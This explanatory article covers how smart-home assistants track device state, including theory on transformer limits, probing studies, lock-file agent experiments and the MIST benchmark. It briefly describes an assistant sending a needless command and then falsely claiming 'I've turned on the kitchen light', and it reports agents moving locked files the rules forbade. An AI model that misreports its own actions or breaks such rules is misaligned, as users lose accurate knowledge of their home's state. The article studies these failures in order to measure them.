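# Why assistants that control devices lose track of state, repeat actions, guess and fail to undo mistakes, and how these failures are tested

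## What a stateful assistant has to decide at each request

A stateful assistant is a language model that can read and change things outside the conversation, such as lights, locks, thermostats, car windows, a calendar or a scheduled nightly job. Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home are two examples. The word "stateful" distinguishes them from models that only look things up. A weather lookup needs nothing from earlier in the conversation, but to carry out "turn it up a bit", the assistant must work out which device "it" is and how loud that device already is. Research on tool use began mostly with lookups. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Stateful Tool Use in Multi-Turn Dialogues*, found that existing benchmarks concentrated on stateless, single-turn requests.

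Stateful assistants can fail in ways that a lookup cannot. They act on outdated information, switch on devices that are already on, guess which of two lamps the user means instead of asking, and fail to undo a mistake after the user corrects them. Each failure is a wrong decision about a single request, and that decision depends on what the assistant can find out about the home.

### Tool calls and state

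A language model produces only text. To let it switch on a lamp, a developer gives it a list of tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. The model writes a tool call, a structured command that other software executes. In the example in Google's *Function Calling with the Gemini API*, the user says "Turn the lights down to a romantic level", and the model writes a call to a function named set_light_values with a brightness of 25 and a warm colour temperature. The call alone does not change the lights. Google's *Function calling tutorial* explains that the developer's application, not the model's interface, controls when and how the function runs. The application returns the result to the model. In Home Assistant, an open-source program for running a home, the result contains the tool's data and a flag for failure, which may come with text such as "Calendar not found". The model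 reads the result before writing another call or a reply to the user.

The state is the current values of everything the assistant can read or change, such as "kitchen light on, brightness 40". *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of 1,100 test tasks for smart-home assistants, writes the state of a home at turn $t$ as

$$H_t = (R, D, \phi, X_t, S)$$

Here $R$ is the set of rooms, $D$ the set of devices, and $\phi$ assigns each device to a room. $X_t$ holds the attributes of every device (power, brightness, target temperature), and $S$ lists the operations each device accepts. Only $X$ carries a time index, because the rooms and devices stay put while their attributes change. A call $a$ takes the home from one state to the next:

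$$H_{t+1} = T(H_t, a)$$

The simulator behind the benchmark checks each call before applying it. If the device doesn't support the operation, or the value is outside the permitted range, the simulator rejects the call and leaves the state unchanged.

The state also includes routines, which are stored rules that run device actions at a set time or when a condition holds, such as "patio light on at 7 on weekends". *MIST* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of spoken smart-home conversations, gives each routine a name, a trigger, an optional condition and a list of actions, and its simulated home stores the routines next to the devices. Deleting a routine therefore changes the state even if no device changes.

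The formula covers only changes made by the assistant's calls, but in most real homes routines also run, people press switches, and some effects arrive late. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates device operations that go on affecting temperature and humidity over time, so a room can keep cooling long after the call to the air conditioner has returned. Real systems therefore record more than a device's current value. According to Home Assistant's *State and state object*, the program stores whether a light is on or off, when it last changed, and what caused the change, such as a person or an automation. The value can also be "unavailable", when the program cannot reach the device, or "unknown". Some devices are flagged to show that the program is only assuming their state.

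### Three ways to know the state

The simplest approach is to write the state into the prompt. *SMH-Bench* tests this in a setting called Direct Reasoning, which gives the model a summary of the whole home along with the request. The model doesn't need to look anything up, but it depends on what the summary's writer included. In *LLM Static Context*, a thread on the Home Assistant forum, a user reported that asking for the living-room light to go up by 20% did not make it brighter. The user found that the prompt listed the devices and their areas but not their brightness, and that other values gave more or less random results. The model can't calculate a 20% increase without knowing the current brightness.

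In a second arrangement, the assistant fetches the state with a query. In the interactive setting of *SMH-Bench*, the model starts with little more than lists of rooms and devices, and must call tools to read attributes and find out which operations a device accepts. This provides fresh readings, but each query takes time and the model has to identify when one is needed. The better arrangement depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 84.1% of tasks with queries and 76.7% with the summary, while GPT-5.4 succeeded on 79.6% with queries and 80.9% with the summary.

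Failing both, the assistant must infer the state from its earlier calls and their results. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025), a test built around a simulated phone, includes a case in which the user wants to send a message while cellular service is off. The call fails with a connection error, and the assistant has to infer the cause, switch the service on, remember that it is now on, and send the message again. If the phone is in low-battery mode, the call to switch on the service also fails, leaving the assistant with two unfinished steps to return to. Inference from history works as long as every change appears in the history, but a change someone makes by hand at a light switch does not.

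An assistant can combine the three, for example by starting from a snapshot in the prompt and relying on the history afterwards. The snapshot then gets older with every turn. An outdated state is a belief about the state that was true until some event made it false.

### Six kinds of reply

Given the state, or a guess at it, the assistant has to choose what sort of reply to make. A dialogue act is the type of move a reply makes, and Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, use the term dialogue policy for the part of a system that picks the next one. For an assistant that controls devices, six acts cover nearly everything (the list adapts the one in MIST):

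- **Confirm:** carry out a valid request and say so.
- **Ask:** put a clarifying question before acting, because the request has more than one plausible reading or lacks a value.
- **Report that nothing needs doing:** the device or routine is already as the user wants it.
- **Report that something does not exist:** the home has no such device or routine.
- **Report status:** answer a question about the current state.
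- **Correct:** revert a mistaken action, meaning restore what it changed, and carry out the request as the user meant it.

Only confirming and correcting change the state. The assistant should make no state-changing calls for the other four acts, so a model that tends strongly to make such calls gets these acts wrong, however well it writes the calls.

Conventional voice assistants handle many of these cases with fixed codes. Google's *Errors and exceptions* lists the codes that a device maker's software can return, such as alreadyOn, noTimerExists, ambiguousZoneName and startRequiresTime, each with a sentence for the speaker to read out. The maker's software detects the problem after the command arrives, and it can check the command against the device itself. A language model often has to detect the same problem before it calls a tool, based on what it has read of the device's state. If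 the tool accepts a second "on" command, it returns no error code to correct the model's mistake.

Two terms describe what repetition does. A no-op is a command that leaves the state unchanged because the requested condition already holds, such as "turn on" sent to a light that is on. In the notation above, $T(H, a) = H$. An idempotent command has the same effect whether the assistant sends it once or several times:

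$$T(T(H, a), a) = T(H, a) \quad \text{for every state } H$$

"Set brightness to 40" is idempotent because sending it twice has the same effect as sending it once. "Raise brightness by 10" is not, since sending it twice takes a light from 40 to 60. Idempotence is a property of the command alone, but whether a command is a no-op also depends on the device's state when the command is sent. "Set to 40" changes a light at 70, then is a no-op if sent again. "Raise by 10" is a no-op when the light is already at full brightness, a case for which Google also has a code, `maxSettingReached`.

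Idempotence matters most when the assistant cannot tell whether a call went through. It can safely repeat "lock the door", but repeating "dispense" to a pet feeder releases a second meal. Home Assistant lets a tool's developer mark it as idempotent, and treats an unmarked tool as unsafe to repeat and possibly destructive. Its marks match those of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, which describes them all as hints, so a model that relies on a mark is trusting the developer to have set it correctly.

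An unnecessary action is any call that the request did not need. Examples include no-ops, reading the same sensor twice for no reason, and making a change that nobody asked for.

### One home and five requests

A small home is enough to show all of this. Its state at the start of each request is:

- front bedroom lamp: off
- back bedroom lamp: off
- kitchen light: on, brightness 40
- living-room speaker: volume 15
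- routines: one, named "morning"

The user is in neither bedroom when speaking.

| Request | Right response | Typical wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn on the bedroom lamp" | Ask which bedroom | Turn on one of the lamps, or both |
| "Turn on the kitchen light" | Say that it is already on, and send no call | Send the call and claim to have turned it on |
| "Set the speaker to 50", then "sorry, I meant 30" | Set 50; after the correction, bring the volume to 30 and acknowledge the change | Leave it at 50, or lower it by 30 |
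| "Delete the gym routine" | Say that no routine has that name | Report a deletion that never happened, or delete "morning" |
| "Turn the kitchen light off", after someone has turned it off at the wall | Read the current state and say that it is already off | Trust the earlier reading, send the call and claim to have turned it off |

How the assistant should handle the first request depends on the state of the home as well as the wording. If the back bedroom lamp were already on, only the front one would be left to turn on, and the assistant might not need to ask which was meant. *SMH-Bench* tested whether each of its ambiguous requests really called for a clarifying question given the current state of the home. Chen and colleagues give their models a stricter rule, that the assistant must ask and never guess if a command could refer to several devices. With both lamps off, the assistant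 should ask under either approach.

Switching on a light that is already on does no obvious harm. The final state is the same either way, so a test that checks only the final state won't detect the extra call. If the assistant has to send a query to learn that the light is on, the query takes as much work as the command it saves. A flat ban on commands that change nothing therefore makes most sense when the state is already in the prompt. The remaining objection is to a reply such as "I've turned on the kitchen light", which is false and hides the fact that the light was already on. The user may want to know this, because they may have meant a different light or the bulb may be dead.

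In the speaker request, the assistant has to decide how much to undo before applying the correction. MIST's instructions call for one call that reverts the mistake and then the corrected call, which here means setting the volume to 15 and then to 30. The first step is hard to justify for a simple volume setting, because 30 replaces 50 either way and the user hears the music dip in between. It becomes essential when the correction names another device. If the user had said "sorry, I meant the kitchen light", the light should go to 50 and the speaker back to 15. The current state no longer includes the 15, so even an assistant with an accurate, up-to-date snapshot has to get it from the history or from a record it kept before acting.

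For the gym routine, the assistant has to check the complete list of routines to confirm that no such routine exists. The closest match on the list is "morning". A delete call with a name that isn't on the list would probably fail, and the assistant could recover by reading the error and reporting it. But deleting "morning" would remove a routine the user wanted to keep.

The wall switch defeats any assistant that works from history alone, and any snapshot taken before the switch moved. The damage in this instance is slight, because "off" is idempotent. A toggle command, which flips a light to whichever state it is not in, would turn the light back on. The opposite request is worse. If the user says "turn the kitchen light on" after someone has switched it off at the wall, an assistant that still has the light down as on, and that avoids no-ops, will answer that it is already on and leave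 the user in the dark. Avoiding no-ops is therefore only as safe as the assistant's information is fresh. (The example assumes a switch that reports its own changes. Some switches cut the power to the bulb, in which case Home Assistant may show the light as "unavailable", and the honest reply is that the assistant cannot reach it.)

### From slots to implicit tracking

Assistants of an older design would have handled "sorry, I meant 30" by overwriting the earlier value, 50, in a field. Jurafsky and Martin trace that design to GUS, a 1977 travel-planning system that represented each task as a frame with slots to fill, such as a departure city and a departure time. In later systems, a component called the dialogue-state tracker wrote out every slot value after each turn, so a user who asked for somewhere cheap and then for Thai food downtown produced the record price=cheap, food=Thai, area=centre.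 This "dialogue state" described what the user wanted, and the state of devices, such as whether a lamp was on, was separate. Williams, Raux and Henderson (2016), in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series*, give the user's goal as their example of what a tracker has to infer. Developers had to fix the slots in advance, and a new service typically needed newly annotated training data. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) calls this problem the "ontology bottleneck". Later systems eased it by reading descriptions of each service's slots in ordinary language, much as models now read descriptions of tools. Tool-calling models then dropped the written record. Lu and colleagues write that the model generates calls directly from what it observes and keeps track of both the conversation and the world implicitly. Some recent agents have restored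 a record. One is StateAct, which *Intent-Driven Situation Tracking for User-Centric Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes as tracking the environment's state at every step. Without such a record, nothing replaces the 50 with the 30. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied eight language models and found that after a user changes a value, the old and new values both remain accessible inside the model and continue to influence what it does next.

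## How language models keep track of changing state: theory, internals and controlled tests

An assistant that keeps no written record has to work out the current volume, lock or lamp setting from the history whenever a request depends on it. Computer scientists study a simplified version of this task, which is to track cups as they are shuffled.

### A shuffle of cups

Three cups stand in a row with a coin under the left one. If someone swaps the left and middle cups, then the middle and right cups, the coin ends up on the right. If they make the same two swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in the middle. Finding the coin requires applying the swaps in order, because neither the number of swaps nor the last swap alone determines where it ends up.

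A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Two permutations carried out in a row amount to a single one, their composition. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the rearrangements in order, the arrangement after all of them is

$$s_n = a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n$$

This has the same form as a home's history, in which each call takes the state $H_t$ to $H_{t+1}$. The word problem is the task of computing the product for sequences of any length. Five cups can be arranged in 120 ways, and $S_5$ is the set of all permutations of five objects.

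Tracking a shuffle becomes hard at five objects. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that a run of any finite automaton can be converted into a shuffle of five objects. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states, whose next state depends only on its present state and the next input. A home whose lamps, locks and routines have finitely many settings fits that description. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) therefore uses five-object shuffles to represent state tracking in general. It shows the same structure in chess games recorded only as starting and target squares, in Python code that swaps the entries of a list, and in a story where Alice and Carl trade coins.

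Many changing states are much easier to follow than the positions of five cups. A single light switch's setting depends only on its last known setting and whether the number of flips since then is odd or even, so the order of the flips doesn't matter.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers and process all positions of the text in parallel within each layer. A longer history adds text to process but no layers. Theorists compare models with circuits to describe what a fixed number of layers rules out. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input's length. Some of these gates check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are on. In the class NC¹, circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of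 the input's length. Barrington's theorem puts the five-cup word problem among the hardest in NC¹.

Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown in 2023 that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided its internal numbers have limited precision (a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length). The 2024 paper extended the result to state-space models such as S4 and Mamba. These read text in order and carry a running summary forward, so they look well suited to state tracking. The summary $h_i$ after the $i$-th piece of input $x_i$ follows the rule

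$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are matrices. Substituting the rule into itself turns the step-by-step procedure into a single sum:

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{i} \left( \prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k \right) B_j x_j$$

In S4 the matrix $A$ is the same at every step, so the products are powers of one matrix. In Mamba the matrices are diagonal, so multiplying them only takes multiplying ordinary numbers. A constant-depth circuit can compute either kind of product without going through the steps in order, so both designs are in TC⁰, as transformers are.

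Therefore, if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, no transformer or state-space model of this kind that answers at once can solve the five-cup problem for every shuffle at every length. In training experiments, transformers, S4 and Mamba's layer all failed to learn permutation composition with a fixed number of layers, while a simple recurrent network learned it with one layer. Merrill and colleagues then modified a state-space model so that its matrix depended on the input in a less restricted way, and it also learned the task with one layer.

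The proof concerns the worst case over unlimited lengths. It gives no length at which a particular model will start to fail.

### The conjecture behind the limit

Nobody had proved TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ when the 2024 paper appeared, and papers from November 2026 still treat it as an assumption. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, calls it a "standard conjecture". *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives upper bounds for transformers that depend on it. AI systems have recently settled related questions. In November 2026 Anthropic released a machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. But Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

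Proving the conjecture would make the limit unconditional but would change nothing for people building assistants. Disproving it would remove this barrier, though a model able to represent the solution might still not learn it from training.

### Which changes in a home are hard

Hardly anyone asks an assistant to shuffle five things. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts state tracking into four levels, each with a counterpart in programming, and the levels translate easily to a home:

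| Kind of change | In a program | In a home |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | `let x = 4` | A lamp's room, fixed at installation |
| Overwritten | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | "Set brightness to 40" |
| Dependent on the old value | `x = x + 5` | A toggle command |
| Exchanged between variables | `x, y = y, x` | "Swap the bedroom and kitchen scenes" |

If commands overwrite a lamp's value, the model needs only the latest one that names the lamp. If they toggle it, the model needs the last known value and every toggle since. Most household commands overwrite a value, so the task behind the $S_5$ limit is fairly unlike ordinary use.

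Under one common assumption about their numerical precision, though, transformers cannot solve every problem built from overwrites at unlimited length. One variant of Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design, can express all four levels of the hierarchy. StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the hierarchy, has sequences of up to about 64,000 changes. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well on it when values were written once or overwritten. When changes depended on old values or exchanged them, their accuracy fell sharply with length, and it was close to zero on the hardest problems. Open models, including two versions of Olmo 3 7B, lost accuracy even on overwriting.

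The kind of change also determines how long a mistake lasts. A missed "set to 40" stops mattering at the next "set" command, but a missed toggle makes every later value wrong until the assistant reads the device again or overwrites the value. In an extreme case that Lee recorded with shuffles, a system misread one event, number 278 of 43,687, and had the wrong state at every position from there to the end.

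### Writing out the steps

The limit applies to models that answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model that reasons in text reads each token it writes (a word or piece of a word) before producing the next, so each token adds another sequential pass through the layers. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after each swap, so it needs only the last arrangement and the next swap, however long the shuffle. Earlier theoretical work, which Lee summarises, showed under standard conjectures that a transformer can solve the five-cup problem if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input.

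A very short chain of steps does not help in this sense. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) contains a lemma for chains that grow only with the logarithm of the input's length $n$. With an alphabet of $|\Sigma|$ symbols, the number of possible chains of length $c \log_2 n$ is

$$|\Sigma|^{c \log_2 n} = n^{c \log_2 |\Sigma|}$$

which is a polynomial in $n$. A constant-depth circuit has room to lay out every possible chain side by side, check which one the model would have written, and read off its answer. The model with the short chain therefore remains in TC⁰. To escape the limit, the chain has to grow faster than the logarithm, though the lemma does not establish exactly how much faster.

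Written steps help even on inputs far too short for any such limit to apply. Lee, who works at the company Attractor Dynamics, gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, short streams of permutations of five items. The model got 3 of 100 two-event streams right without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 when it wrote out intermediate steps. The wrong answers typically copied the latest event as if it were the new state, much as an assistant told to "raise it by 10" might record the volume as 10. Lee cautions that a theorem about unlimited lengths does not establish the cause of errors on finite inputs.

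Writing out the steps also fails when the stream of events is long enough. The same model tracked every stream of 8, 16 and 32 events correctly, but only 6 of 8 streams of 128 events and 1 of 4 streams of 256. The strongest commercial models can track longer sequences. Lee gave each of ten models five documents, each listing 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five right, while four models, including GPT-6 Luna, got none right.

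Lee then had models only list the swaps, and used an ordinary program to apply them in order. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document, including some models that had solved none of the 1,000-swap documents by reasoning. The models could read individual changes, but the weaker ones failed at combining them. A regular expression (a fixed text-matching pattern) also extracted the swaps perfectly, because every line had the same format. Using the program also cut Sonnet's median time for a 1,000-swap document from 136 seconds to about 10.

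A household conversation contains far fewer changes, but reasoning still adds delay. Sonnet wrote about 3,000 reasoning tokens for a document with only 100 swaps. Someone waiting for a lamp to come on will notice a pause, so developers have a reason to switch reasoning off. Lee's 27-billion-parameter model did worst in that setting.

### Two mechanisms in trained models

Theory shows what a model could compute. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied what models do when trained to compose permutations, mainly using probes and activation patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a quantity, such as the current arrangement, from the model's internal activations. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on an altered input, overwrites some of its activations with those from the original input, and checks whether the original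 answer comes back. If it does, the model was using those activations.

The obvious method is to carry the arrangement forward one swap at a time, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that the models did so. The models consistently learned one of two other mechanisms. The first, the associative algorithm, relies on the fact that grouping does not change a product:

$$a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4 = (a_1 a_2)(a_3 a_4)$$

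In its first layer the model combines neighbouring pairs. The next layer combines pairs of pairs, and the span doubles with each layer after that. After layer $l$, the activations at position $t$ hold the combined effect of the latest $2^l$ rearrangements:

$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1} \cdots a_t$$

A shuffle of eight rearrangements therefore takes three layers, and one of a thousand takes ten. This is far fewer than one layer per rearrangement, but it still fits the theoretical limit, because a model with a fixed number of layers can only handle shuffles up to some length.

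The other mechanism, the parity-associative algorithm, starts with a shortcut: the model works out whether a permutation is equivalent to an odd or an even number of swaps, which takes a constant number of layers. That rules out half of the 120 arrangements of five objects. The model then finds the right one among the remaining 60 by doubling, as before. This second stage appears hard to learn robustly, and models that use the shortcut sometimes do worse on long sequences. Chance largely determines which mechanism a training run produces, so two models with the same design and similar scores on short histories may behave differently on long ones. Li and colleagues could steer the outcome with an intermediate training task that encouraged or discouraged the shortcut.

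### Gathering the facts at the last moment

Those models had been trained on permutations, whereas an assistant's model is trained on ordinary text and has to track changes described in words. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with a test about boxes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. The main analysis used CodeLlama-13B, with further tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-70B. All three are old by the standards of late 2026 and had to answer without reasoning first.

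If a model tracked the contents of every box as it read, its activations at the final word before the answer should contain the location of every object. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read these locations from the activations. For objects that the text had mentioned, the probes identified the right box less than 30% of the time, against about 12% by chance. Probes trained only to detect whether an object was in the box named in the question were right nearly 90% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model evidently gathered the facts about a box from across the text once the question named that box. The researchers also found that it combined the changes in parallel, with no sign that it applied them one after another across its layers.

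Li and colleagues' models did build up the effect of a sequence across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the texts. Each instruction about a box names the object it moves, so a model can often find the answer by searching for names. In a pure shuffle, an instruction such as "swap the first and third" gives only positions, so the model has to work out what is in them.

Searching for names works well for additions, but after a removal the model has to leave out a name that appears in the text. CodeLlama did this by attaching a kind of tag to the removed object, which made the model less likely to list it later. The tag was attached only to the object, so removing the jar from one box made the model less likely to list a jar in any box. When Tang and colleagues erased the tag at the object's name, the model listed the removed object again. Erasing the corresponding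 signal at the box number did not have this effect, even though the activations there also recorded the removal.

The original test could not reveal the problem because each object appeared in only one box, so a model that removed the object from every box still gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 new examples for each of three situations in which such a tag should cause errors. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

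| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both hold a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

The errors matched the prediction, and the larger model made fewer of them. Erasing the tag brought the object back in about 60% to 75% of the failures in the first two situations. It worked less well for the peach, where the model also has to get the order of two instructions right.

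Each situation has a likely counterpart in a home, although Tang and colleagues did not test devices. The hat resembles a command that has no effect, such as cancelling an alarm on the kitchen speaker when only the bedroom speaker has one. The model would probably then treat the bedroom alarm as cancelled. The pills correspond to two alarms set for 7:00 in different rooms, and the peach to a routine that the user deletes and then creates again. A test suite in which every device has a unique name and every deletion succeeds would miss all of these errors, as the original box test did.

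### Four files and their locks

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested models that had to issue commands and follow a rule while the state changed, whereas the models in the box test could not act. Their simulated file system contains three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for up to eight turns. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file. The agent is told which file was toggled, but not whether it is now locked.

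The opening message lists every lock, and the full history of commands and results stays in the prompt. The agent can therefore always work out a file's current lock state by taking the last value it saw and flipping it once for each toggle since. It can also use a turn to run a command that reports the lock. With three toggles in an episode, the task is far from any limit set by complexity theory.

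Mouseli and Moayedi varied two things separately. The agent either reasoned before each command or gave the command directly, using the same model weights in both cases. The prompt for each later turn then kept either only the agent's earlier commands, or also the text of its earlier replies (its notes), or everything including the reasoning. They counted an attempt as eligible if the agent tried to move or delete a file that was still waiting in the log folder, and measured

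$$V = \frac{\text{attempts on locked files}}{\text{all eligible attempts}}$$

They ran 500 episodes per condition with Qwen3-8B and 300 with Qwen3.5-9B. They also tested Qwen3-8B on episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles, running 300 per condition.

| Reasons before each command? | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
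| No | Commands only | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and notes | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Everything | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning at the moment of action. In the eight-turn episodes with Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points even when it was removed from the prompt before the next turn. Keeping it in the prompt lowered the rate by another half a point, which could be chance. Qwen3-8B also completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without, so the agents did not lower the rate by doing less. The direct agent did check locks, almost twice as often as the reasoning agents.

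Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in the sixteen-turn episodes, where it cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Keeping only the notes made no difference there.

These are two small models from one developer working on a toy task, so the percentages don't indicate how often a leading model would err in a real house. Size does seem to help. Reasoning lowered the rate in all five Qwen3 models compared, but by 11.5 points in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, against 20.5 points in the 8-billion model. The prompt also keeps the full history, whereas an assistant that trims or summarises old turns might depend more on its notes.

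### Notes that go out of date

Notes did help models that chose the next command without reasoning first. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with 400 saved decisions per model. With only past commands in the prompt, Qwen3-8B targeted a locked file in 5.25% of decisions, compared with 1.5% when the prompt also included its notes. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 9.75% to 1%. At least when the prompt also included the earlier reasoning, part of the gain came from the models attempting fewer moves overall.

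A note such as "beta.log is unlocked" is correct only until the next toggle. To see what happens then, the researchers selected 75 points per model where the latest note correctly described a file as unlocked, and announced a toggle that locked it. Without notes or reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 of the 75 cases. With its notes in the prompt it did so in 31. The announcement was right there in the prompt, more recent than the note, and the model mostly acted on the note. This is an outdated state in the sense used earlier, except that the model wrote the outdated value itself. (Simulated homes with many devices produce outdated values on a larger scale.)

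Reasoning before the command made the agent respond to the toggle, but not reliably. Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the same file had been toggled earlier in the episode, and the reasoning ended with the wrong conclusion that it was unlocked. Mouseli and Moayedi suspected that the model was confusing the new announcement with an old one, so they labelled each announcement with its place in the sequence, as in "Event after command 4". In a fresh run, the labels halved the unsafe moves from 26 to 13. They made no clear difference to the agent that did not reason, and little to Qwen3.5-9B, which often checked the file instead of acting. A developer could easily add such labels to an assistant's event log.

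### A correct state table is not enough

If the difficulty were only in working out the state, giving the model the answer should solve it. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by placing an accurate table of every file's lock and location immediately before the command, in 400 saved situations per model. They compared it with no reasoning and with the model's own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B the results were:

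| Placed before the command | Eligible attempts | Attempts on locked files | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Accurate state table | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 | 6% |

The table lowered the rate per attempt, but the model attempted more than twice as many moves, so it tried to move locked files more often in total. Qwen3.5-9B showed a similar pattern, with rates of 40%, 16% and 4%. Extra text alone did not help. A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning left the rates almost unchanged, and reasoning written for a different episode raised Qwen3-8B's rate per attempt.

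The ordinary episodes support the same conclusion. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 112 of its violations involved log files. In 106 of these, the last value the prompt gave for the file was "locked" and no toggle had changed it since, so outdated information explains few of the errors. The model apparently used reasoning both to work out what was locked and to connect that to what the task allowed, and the table could replace only the first use.

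Including an accurate state in a home assistant's prompt therefore removes one source of error, but a small model that answers immediately may still take actions that conflict with that state.

Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether a file was locked. When Qwen3-8B was given the reasoning from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, which it never did with its own reasoning. In at most two pairs did switching the history while keeping the reasoning fixed change whether the model moved the file. The command followed the written reasoning almost regardless of the history, so a wrong conclusion in the reasoning leads directly to a wrong action.

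Asking a model about the state does not reliably show how it will act. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could tell locked files from unlocked ones almost perfectly when the last stated value was still current, yet it committed most of its violations on the same kind of files. After an odd number of toggles, its answers favoured the outdated value and were worse than chance. Patching showed that its answers and its choice of command depended on different parts of the prompt. An assistant can therefore answer "is the front door locked?" correctly and still send the wrong command to the lock.

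## The MIST benchmark: code and conversation scored separately

It is worth scoring an assistant's commands and replies separately, because a model that describes a lock correctly may still send it the wrong command. Chen and colleagues did this in MIST, a dataset of spoken smart-home conversations they released in May 2026. It has 10,000 conversations, averaging 5.6 user turns each, with 88.1 hours of speech in total. At every turn, the tested model receives the newest request as audio, and the home's layout, its current state and the conversation so far as text. The model must write a command, or the word "None", and then a reply to the user.

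The prompt always contains the current state, so the model mostly has to decide whether to act, ask or leave the home unchanged. For corrections, it also has to recover an earlier value.

### How a program writes the conversations

A program randomly generates each home, which has up to three floors. It fills the rooms from a catalogue of 50 device types with 27 capabilities, such as brightness, volume and locking. Placement rules keep ovens in kitchens and sprinklers outdoors. An object called the Home State stores the value of every capability and every routine, and the program updates it after each turn.

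For each turn the program picks one of six interaction patterns:

| Pattern | Example | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Device action | "turn off everything on the second floor" | Send one command per device and confirm |
| Routine change | "turn on the patio light on weekends at 7am" | Create, update or delete the routine and confirm, or say that no such routine exists |
| Correction | "actually, I meant to set the volume to 30" | Revert the mistake, then carry out the corrected request |
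| Ambiguity | "turn on the light", with several lights in the home | Ask which one |
| Redundancy | A request to turn on a light that is already on | Say so and send no command |
| Status | A question about the current state | Query the devices and report |

The program then checks the Home State to build a request that fits the pattern. This check is symbolic, meaning that it compares stored values and names and involves no language model. Suppose the request is to set capability $c$ of device $d$ to the value $v$. With $X_t$ standing for the device attributes at turn $t$, as before, the request is redundant when

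$$X_t(d, c) = v$$

For ambiguity, let $M(r)$ be the set of devices that fit the wording of request $r$. The request is ambiguous when

$$|M(r)| > 1$$

The program looks for three kinds of collision: devices that share a name, rooms of the same type, and devices of the same type within one room. It gives rooms of the same type different colours, so a user with two bedrooms can ask for the light in the "Blue Bedroom". If the request leaves out the colour, the assistant should ask a clarifying question.

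The program produces redundant or ambiguous requests with adjustable probabilities, so their frequency in MIST is a design choice and does not indicate how often people make such requests at home.

A program starts each request from a fixed template and stores the correct response. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest of the three Google models in the study, then rewrites the request to suit an invented user with one of three levels of expertise and one of more than 100 personalities, from "cheerful and bubbly" to "grumpy and irritable". If the rewrite drops a word such as "blue", the stored response becomes wrong. A set of rules then adds repeated words and false starts. Speech-synthesis software reads the text aloud in an American, British or Australian accent, at varying pitch and speed, and the program adds random noise.

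### Scoring the commands

Execution match is the percentage of turns in which the model's commands leave the simulated home in the right state. For each turn, the evaluation program loads the correct state from the end of the previous turn, runs the model's commands, and compares every device and routine with the reference. A mistake in one turn therefore doesn't carry over to the next, although it would in a real house.

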